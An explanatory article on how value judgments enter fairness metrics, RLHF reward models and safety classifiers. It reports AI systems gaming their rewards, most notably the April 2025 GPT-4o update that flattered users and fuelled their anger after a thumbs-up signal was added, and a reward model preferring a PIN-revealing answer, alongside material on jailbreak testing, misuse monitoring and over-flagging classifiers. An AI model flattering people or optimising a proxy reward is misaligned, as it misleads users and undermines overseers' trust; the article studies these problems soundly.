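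Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect, but they did not say how close for a given tolerance. Smola and Smola give a usable figure for two of the metrics. For a yes-or-no decision, add the gap in the share flagged to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The total can't be smaller than the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the share of true cases flagged and the share of other people flagged. For the benefit claims above, using group B's rates, that is

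$$0.25 \times (0.60 - 0.133) \approx 0.117$$

or nearly 12 points. The imaginary city's actual total is 52, so it may have plenty of room to improve. But if it tolerated only five points on each, ten in all, it could not keep a model that separates good claims from bad ones as well as this one does in group B. The same calculation for COMPAS gives a minimum of only 3.5 points. The conflict between parity and equal error rates is therefore mild where base rates are close, and it becomes hard to avoid as they move apart.

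Work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, described in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), avoids part of the problem by requiring calibration for the scores but equal error rates only for the decisions people make from them. Both requirements can then be met under certain conditions. This approach suits an agency that publishes a score and also controls the decision rule, but it is less useful to a company that sells scores to courts and lets each judge decide how to use them.

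A tolerance in percentage points also becomes easier to meet as a system flags fewer people. If the city's model caught only 10% of bad claims instead of 60%, with its flags still 60% correct, the false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 2.2%. Predictive value and the share of bad claims missed would still be equal across the groups, so all three gaps would now be under five points. An honest claimant in group A would still be three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, but a dashboard would show a warning only if it divided one rate by the other instead of subtracting them.

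## Choosing what a reward model rewards

While people can ignore or dispute the proxies on a fairness dashboard, a reward model's score goes straight into training, where software repeatedly adjusts a chatbot to raise it. Any value judgment in the score can therefore affect every answer the chatbot later writes, including answers to questions the reward model's builders never considered. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of answers.

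### From comparisons to a score

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to suggest a drink. The chatbot drafts two answers, one suggesting coffee and the other tea, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects such choices on many prompts, then trains the reward model to give higher scores to the answers raters tend to pick.

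Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks $A$ over $B$. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, which means minimising the average of

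$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater picked and $y_l$ the one that lost. If 60% of raters pick coffee, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

The raters' work is then finished. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this process would end with the chatbot always giving the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters had picked it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

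$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The trained chatbot gives each answer a probability $\pi$, and the original model gave it a probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the developer chooses its weight, $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the exact solution:

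$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the original model suggested coffee and tea equally often, the odds that the trained model suggests coffee are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 58 to 1, so when 60% of raters prefer coffee, the model suggests it in 98% of its answers. The table gives the share of answers suggesting coffee for other weights and starting points.

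| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Original model suggested coffee 50% of the time | Original model suggested coffee 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

A high weight preserves the original model's tendencies, even where most raters disagreed with them, while a low weight exaggerates the majority's lead. Xiao and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward model captured the raters' preferences perfectly.

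### What became of the 40%

At $\beta = 0.1$, the 40% of raters who picked tea have almost no influence on what the chatbot suggests. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt. If the prompt were an arithmetic problem and 40% of raters had picked a wrong answer, the chatbot would be right 98% of the time, which is better than its raters. But people would hardly ever see the minority view if the prompt were about assisted dying. Developers usually apply the same penalty weight to both kinds of prompt.

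In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority view disappears. They propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in answers. A practical version reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% to 41% in tests on two small language models. But a developer who used it for every question would also reproduce the raters' mistakes in arithmetic. To avoid this, someone would have to decide which questions have a right answer, and people sometimes disagree about that.

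The score also omits the reason for the split. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every rater was torn between the two drinks, or that 60% were sure of coffee and 40% were sure of tea. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

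They illustrate it with an imaginary company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80 of 100 raters find the answer without the grant better by 1 point on some scale of usefulness, and the other 20 find the answer with the grant better by 20 points. Mentioning the grant is more useful on average, by

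$$\frac{20 \times 20 - 80 \times 1}{100} = 3.2 \text{ points.}$$

But raters only say which answer they prefer, so in the data the answer that mentions the grant loses 80–20. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that were equally likely at first, the chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons, even from an unlimited number of them. They also doubt that the average is always the right target, since it gives extra weight to strong feelings and could lead a system to serve a small group with extreme views.

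Their main result identifies the voting rule that standard training applies, usually without anyone having chosen it. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who pick $a$ over $b$. With unlimited data and comparisons that cover all pairs evenly, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

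With two answers this is majority rule, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. If the developer had never shown anyone C, which no rater puts first, A would have won. So the developer's choice of which answers to show raters can decide the result.

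Raters can also change the result by lying. If the 60 who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such lying, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same weakness.

### Raters, instructions and reasons

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) write that outsiders usually know little about who the raters are. To look for one possible consequence, they tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used software to rewrite 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically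 significant for 12. In one example, a model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the software changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and rewrote the answers to match, the model gave the higher score to the answer that revealed a PIN.

All 17 models also scored the mainstream versions of answers above the rewritten ones. But the software that rewrote them may have produced awkward text, since students who spoke the dialect had rated one of its two components only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On pairs of texts written by people, nine of the 17 models significantly favoured the African American Language version, although Mire and colleagues had to score those texts without a prompt. The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is therefore mixed, and awkward wording may also explain part of the lost accuracy.

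The instructions given to raters can have a much larger effect. Anthropic, an AI developer, has published a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful answer from some pairs and the less harmful answer from others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

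| Ratings used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was useless for judging helpfulness, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The standard mixture was a compromise that depended on how much of each kind of data it contained. For the last row, the researchers trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, then used a value near the bottom as the score. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has a wide range, so it scores low. The range records disagreement that a single score would lose. Using the low end also lets a bad rating on one criterion outweigh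 a good rating on the other, which makes sense for jailbreaks but is probably too cautious for tasks such as writing jokes.

Developers must also decide which of the raters' reasons should count. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a method for correcting reward models that favour answers for superficial or undesirable reasons. One of its tests groups seven qualities under superficial bias: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Someone following a recipe has a good reason to want a concrete answer, though few people would defend sycophancy. Another test uses 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the answer that was shorter or had less formatting. Developers overrule raters when they call a preference superficial, but this test takes the raters' choice as the right answer.

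### What the reward leaves out

Leaving something out of a reward is also a value judgment, because it gives that thing a weight of zero. The system can then sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in something the reward includes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, people value several features of the world. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and limited resources prevent a system from raising them all indefinitely. The designer writes a reward that depends on only some of these features and rises whenever one of those does. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the reward because the others are harder to measure.

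They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every feature missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible level. To see why, suppose the diversity of content, which the reward omits, were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it slightly without affecting the reward and use the freed resources to raise advertising revenue. That would increase the reward, so the system could not have reached its final state.

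This does not yet show that anyone is worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem assumes a condition they call compactness, which is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising an incomplete reward eventually lowers true value below any given level, provided that some feature missing from the reward can fall far enough.

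That proviso is important, as Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), shows with a small example. Suppose true value is $x + y$, where $x$ might be happiness and $y$ beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best possible state has $x$ and $y$ both at about 3.32, for a total value of 6.64. A system that maximises $x$ alone will push $y$ down to zero and $x$ up to $\log_2 19$, so true value ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at $(3,3)$, where value was 6, but a gain if it started at $(2,2)$, where value was 4. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimising the incomplete reward raises or lowers true value.

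Neth also finds the condition too strict because it excludes any measure of value that has a floor. Optimising the wrong thing can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the condition with Actual Balance, which requires that some feature missing from the reward is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If both are true, complete optimisation of the reward will leave people worse off than they are now. Actual Balance holds at $(3,3)$, because no state with $y = 0$ is worth more than 4.25, and fails at $(2,2)$.

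Neth's version is more useful to someone choosing a reward because it draws attention to how much of the unmeasured quality already exists. A reward that ignores honesty can do more harm to a fairly honest chatbot than to one that already flatters everybody. But both versions describe only what happens in the long run, not how soon the damage will begin.

Reward models don't fit this theory neatly, because raters judge whole answers rather than a list of features, and the penalty weighted by $\beta$ stops training well short of the limit. But raters can judge only what they see. If nobody follows up on whether the advice worked, or whether the user came to depend on the chatbot, those outcomes affect the reward only through raters' guesses. Experiments had already shown the risk in practice. As Neth notes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing too hard against a simplified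 reward model eventually made true performance worse.

Listing every feature would not be enough if the weights were wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate step and a large one for reaching the goal. Going on to the goal means spending a very long time in a state that earns little, so the system can earn more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing users as a step towards helping them could keep pleasing them without helping them.

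Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward regularly as circumstances change. Their guarantees require the designer to know how much each feature matters at each moment, and Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure such things. Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which works only if somebody notices the decline.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

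On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this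 an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy as part of the release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave the favourable results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

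The users in the trial may have reported their reactions accurately. But a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, while OpenAI wanted to know whether the answer was good for them. When the company concluded that thumbs-up ratings were a poor guide to what was good for users, it put its own judgment above their expressed preferences. Most people would probably agree with OpenAI in this case, but the company was still deciding whose judgment should count.

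In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. The new test addresses a known omission. The second promise may matter more, because it gives testers a way to stop a release over a problem that nobody has yet learned to measure.

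### Values that raters did not supply

Raters are only one source of a reward model's values. Developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model on comparisons. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models by scoring every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human choices, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

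*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 54 questions and lists of words that experts had sorted by the values they express. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences.

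They then trained their own pairs of reward models that differed only in their base model. The difference narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. One pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

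Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, and the effects were medium-sized. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" may not give noticeably different scores to two paragraphs of advice about a job offer. But the finding adds to the problem Xiao and colleagues describe, because an original model's habits can affect the finished chatbot through the reward as well as the penalty. A developer who picks a base model only for its speed or price is therefore also choosing values.

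Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven openly available reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 social groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, was similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding prompts that asked for a particular group's point of view did not overcome these biases.

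The order of the groups is stronger evidence than the size of the match, because a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. A developer could double every score without changing which answer scores higher in any comparison, but Elle's percentages would become more lopsided. This may partly explain why the overall match with respondents to another survey ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another.

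Benchmarks of reward models are a weak guide to these biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and studied five leading ones closely. The leading models tended to give lower scores to stereotypes about race and religion but higher scores to stereotypes about gender and occupation. A developer who averaged the results across all four categories could get a number close to zero and conclude that a model was neutral. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52). For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, so models with higher benchmark scores tended, if anything, to do worse.

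Designing these tests also involves choices. In one test, a reward model scores a stereotyped sentence and an irrelevant one, and is marked correct if it scores the irrelevant one higher. Four of the five leading models gave the stereotyped sentence the higher score in 87% to 95% of cases. A developer could improve that result by training a model to reward irrelevant text. The wording of a test can matter even more. On questions about everyday morality, the model with the highest RewardBench score of the five was right 39% of the time with one template and 99.6% when the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against treating such differences as differences in ethical judgment.

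### Written rubrics and constitutions

Some developers use written criteria instead of, or alongside, raters' overall preferences. A rubric lists the qualities of a good answer and gives points for each. A constitution is a longer statement of principles, and some developers have drafted theirs with help from the public. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using such principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings.

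Writing the criteria down exposes choices that stay hidden when raters just pick the better of two answers. Suppose one answer scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, and another scores 6 and 8. With equal weights the second wins by 14 points to 13, but if accuracy counts double the first wins by 22 to 20. Anyone who reads the rubric can see the weights and object to them. Raters who pick the better answer each apply their own weights, and the reward model combines these in a way that nobody can inspect. A rubric also makes omissions visible. These matter because a system rewarded only for the listed qualities has no incentive to preserve a quality that earns no points and does not contribute to one that does, which is close to the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

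Other choices are left to whoever interprets the text. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may be judging by different standards without anyone recording it. A language model judge may be more consistent, but its interpretation of "kind" or "harmful" could reflect the leanings of its base model. Christian and colleagues' results make this plausible, although they did not test models that judge by a constitution. Principles also conflict. If one requires honesty and another requires kindness, the judge has to decide how a model should respond to someone's bad poem, unless the people who wrote the principles ranked them.

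The GPT-4o episode shows that a written principle achieves little if nothing in training or testing enforces it. OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI took adherence to the Model Spec into account when choosing its reward signals. But the thumbs-up signal rewarded agreement, and no test before release checked whether the model followed the rule against sycophancy. People who read the Model Spec could see that ChatGPT was not supposed to flatter them, but not how much a thumbs-up counted in its training.

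## Defining harm and setting the threshold for a safety classifier

Developers often add a safety classifier when they want to enforce a written rule on every message instead of relying on training to instill it. Someone writes a definition of harm, people label example messages, and the classifier learns to predict their labels. The classifier then scores each new message, and software acts on any message that scores above the operator's threshold.

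Perspective API illustrates these steps well. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores text for "toxicity", and will close it at the end of 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They are highly critical of Perspective, but warn that it may look worse than its rivals only because Jigsaw published more about it than other companies publish about theirs.

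### Comments that make people leave

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "that is likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition suits a newspaper that wants busy comment pages, but it works less well for other purposes, since a calm comment that repeats a lie about a minority could do harm without making anyone leave.

The definition doesn't specify who has to leave for a comment to count as toxic, and papers word it differently. Hartmann and colleagues quote it with "people", *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) with "someone", and *Critical Perspectives* (2023) with "you". Almost any comment about abortion could make someone leave, but far fewer would drive away most readers. *Critical Perspectives* had to choose a rule to build a set of test sentences for the classifier. It counted a text as toxic if some person or group, even a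 minority, would probably leave after reading it. A rule based only on the typical reader would classify some of the same sentences as harmless.

It is also doubtful that toxic comments generally drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. They also cite *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), which found that toxic conversations tended to have larger and deeper reply trees. That study used Perspective's scores to identify toxic tweets, so comments that score highly can keep a conversation going. A long quarrel between two people may still have driven off many others, but these findings suggest that the effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

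### A looser rule for the labels

A classifier learns from labels, and Perspective's labels did not follow its published definition of toxicity. That definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, annotators could label a comment toxic if it met only one of these two conditions.

Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude, 60 would probably drive people away, and 40 are both. Under the published definition, only the 40 that are both are toxic. Under the annotators' rule, a comment is toxic if it is either, which makes 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 toxic comments. Two-thirds of the toxic labels would then go to comments that don't meet the definition users read, which might include friendly swearing or a polite post so long that people leave.

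Annotators also disagree about what is rude. For the first version of Perspective, ten people labelled each of 100,000 comments, but Jigsaw did not document who they were. That matters because toxicity ratings vary with annotators' politics and beliefs. In two online studies reported in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked participants of varied backgrounds and politics to rate posts containing anti-Black language, vulgarity or African-American English. More conservative participants, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African-American English toxic.

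Whoever hires the annotators can change a label without changing the instructions and without any annotator making a mistake. For example, 30% of one group of annotators might call a post in dialect toxic, while 60% of another group would. If four-fifths of the annotators come from the first group, 36% of them will call the post toxic, and a majority vote will mark it harmless. If four-fifths come from the second group, 54% will call it toxic, and the vote will mark it toxic.

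Developers could record people's disagreement about a post instead of settling it by majority vote. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to give scores that reflect how much people agree, so that contested posts can be identified. An operator would still have to decide what to do with a post that 45% of people find toxic.

### One score for every setting

Perspective scores a sentence or short passage without information about who wrote it, who will read it or what came before. "You idiot" gets the same score whether it comes from an old friend or from a stranger in a quarrel. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* points out that people wrote the comments in response to an article or a thread, which the classifier ignores. The paper also notes that Perspective's documentation lists automated moderation as a "use to avoid". An editor could still use the scores to sort comments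 for a human moderator, who can read the thread.

Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure other concepts, such as hate speech. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, so a rude remark about a referee's eyesight may be toxic but is not hate speech. Some researchers acknowledged the difference and used a narrower Perspective score, "identity attack", as a proxy for hate speech. Others set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model and reported toxicity scores as if they were direct measures of it.

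Gervais and colleagues, whom Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgments of incivility in congressional tweets and found that no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags, so a score of 0.33 could mean that both shares were only a third. This is strong evidence against using Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility in Congress, though it reveals little about how well Perspective measures toxicity.

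There is a reasonable argument for using a classifier despite its flaws. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced a broad set of tests for language models, used Perspective while admitting that the tests lacked context and clarity about who decides what is toxic. The researchers preferred it to newer detectors because it was well studied and its limitations were well known. They also released all the text the models generated, so anyone who distrusted the scores could try another detector.

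### Who bears the errors

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Later studies, which Hartmann and colleagues summarise, found that it disproportionately flags LGBTQ content, African-American English and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed for their own use. It also labels replies that oppose hate as hateful. Yet it misses much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups, especially when the writer relies on hints and background knowledge instead of slurs.

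The same people can therefore suffer from both kinds of error, when the classifier flags their harmless posts and passes abuse aimed at them. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because raising it would spare more of their posts but let through more abuse, and lowering it would do the opposite. Better labels, or information about the speaker and the conversation, could reduce both errors.

A single threshold can also protect speakers of one language better than speakers of another. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, a website would block the English word and publish the Hindi one. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi word would probably flag many harmless English comments. One pair of words is little evidence about Perspective's overall error rate in Hindi. Perspective errs in the other direction with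 German, which it rates as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Outsiders can measure these disparities but can't explain them, because Jigsaw did not publish enough about how it collected the annotations. The cause could be who the annotators were, what instructions they received or which texts they read.

Some developers also used Perspective to remove "toxic" text before training a language model. When Perspective wrongly flags text in African-American English, the model has fewer examples of the dialect to learn from and may handle it worse. If the developer also uses Perspective to test the finished model, the test won't reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues think the two uses amplify each other's errors, though they base this on earlier studies and a literature review, not their own experiment.

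### The costs behind a threshold

An operator who has a score still has to decide when to act on it. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is at least as good when

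$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

This is the calculation Jeffrey did for skating on the frozen lake, applied to messages. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The formula also gives the judgment implied by a threshold. The security firm that blocked messages only at 0.8 or above was treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there had thought of it that way.

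Researchers have often turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels with an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7, frequently without reporting it. If the scores were calibrated, so that 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 were toxic, that threshold would treat a false alarm as about 2.3 times as bad as a miss (0.7/0.3). But Perspective's scores were not calibrated to any real-world quantity. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the score does not correspond to agreement among annotators, to severity or to how common toxicity is, though *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, a higher proportion than in most comment sections.

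The difference can be large enough to reverse the judgment. Suppose that a score of 0.7 is a correct probability in the half-and-half dataset, where it means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. Now use the classifier on a website where only 5% of comments are toxic. The odds there are

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{5}{95}\approx 0.123$$

which is a probability of about 11%. An operator who blocks comments at that point is treating a miss as roughly eight times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who had chosen 0.7 in order to protect free expression would be doing the opposite without knowing it.

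Choosing a threshold for the text at hand is more careful than borrowing one from an unrelated study. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* tuned its threshold using 3,000 tweets labeled by people. But anyone tuning a threshold has to decide what makes one better than another, and a common measure such as F1 counts one false alarm and one miss as equally bad.

How serious an error is also depends on the kind of harm and on what happens after a flag. Missing a request for help with a nerve agent is much worse than missing a swear word, so a single threshold for both makes little sense. A false alarm does almost no harm if software only logs the message, more if it blocks the message, and much more if it closes someone's account. An operator could reasonably use one classifier with a different threshold for each of these actions.

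### When harm is rare

A classifier that looks excellent in a test can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and a classifier detects 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 950 harmful messages and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are right.

The operator could truthfully call this classifier 99% accurate, since it classifies 989,960 of the million messages correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. For half the flags to be correct without missing more harmful messages, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

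Whether 9,990 false alarms are too many depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The classifier raises about 10.5 false alarms for each harmful message it catches, so blocking everything it flags is better than blocking nothing if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But 10.5 is an average over all flagged messages. Those just above the threshold are more likely to be harmless than the rest, so an operator might do better still by raising the threshold and letting some of them through.

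A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models. After each answer, software prompts Claude for a short assessment of the conversation, including how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would catch 780 harmful conversations per million and raise 9,990 false alarms. Reviewers could start with the most urgent cases, so the false alarms would be less of a problem than if each one blocked a user.

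The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not how well harm is detected. If both miss the same kind of misuse, that failure does not lower the figure. Zhang and colleagues report that their method found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which shows that no existing set of flags is a complete record of harm.

For the most serious harms, an estimate of one harmful message in 1,000 is probably far too high. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Nobody knows how many went undetected. But if only one message in a million were harmful, even a classifier with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each harmful message.

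### Lists of harms

Most newer classifiers for chatbots, often called guard models, replace a single idea such as toxicity with a list of harm categories. Many take their categories from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the consortium's members drew up the first version of the list over ten weeks, refining the definitions as they wrote and reviewed test prompts. They compared the list with 17 others and found similar categories.

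The lists that developers now use still differ in length and in who controls them.

| System | Categories | Where the categories come from |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 | MLCommons |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 13 | Based on the MLCommons list |
| LLaVA Guard | 9 by default | Its developers' default list |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | Fixed by OpenAI |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 28, in 9 groups | An existing list called S-Eval, which operators can change |
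| DynaGuard | No fixed number | Rules that each user writes |

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the categories of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which include defamation, violations of intellectual property and erotica alongside violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. Many people would not want a chatbot to treat erotica as a safety problem. Another category, "specialized advice", covers financial, medical and legal advice. A doctor may think a chatbot's guess about a rash is dangerous, while someone who can't afford a doctor may think a refusal to answer is worse.

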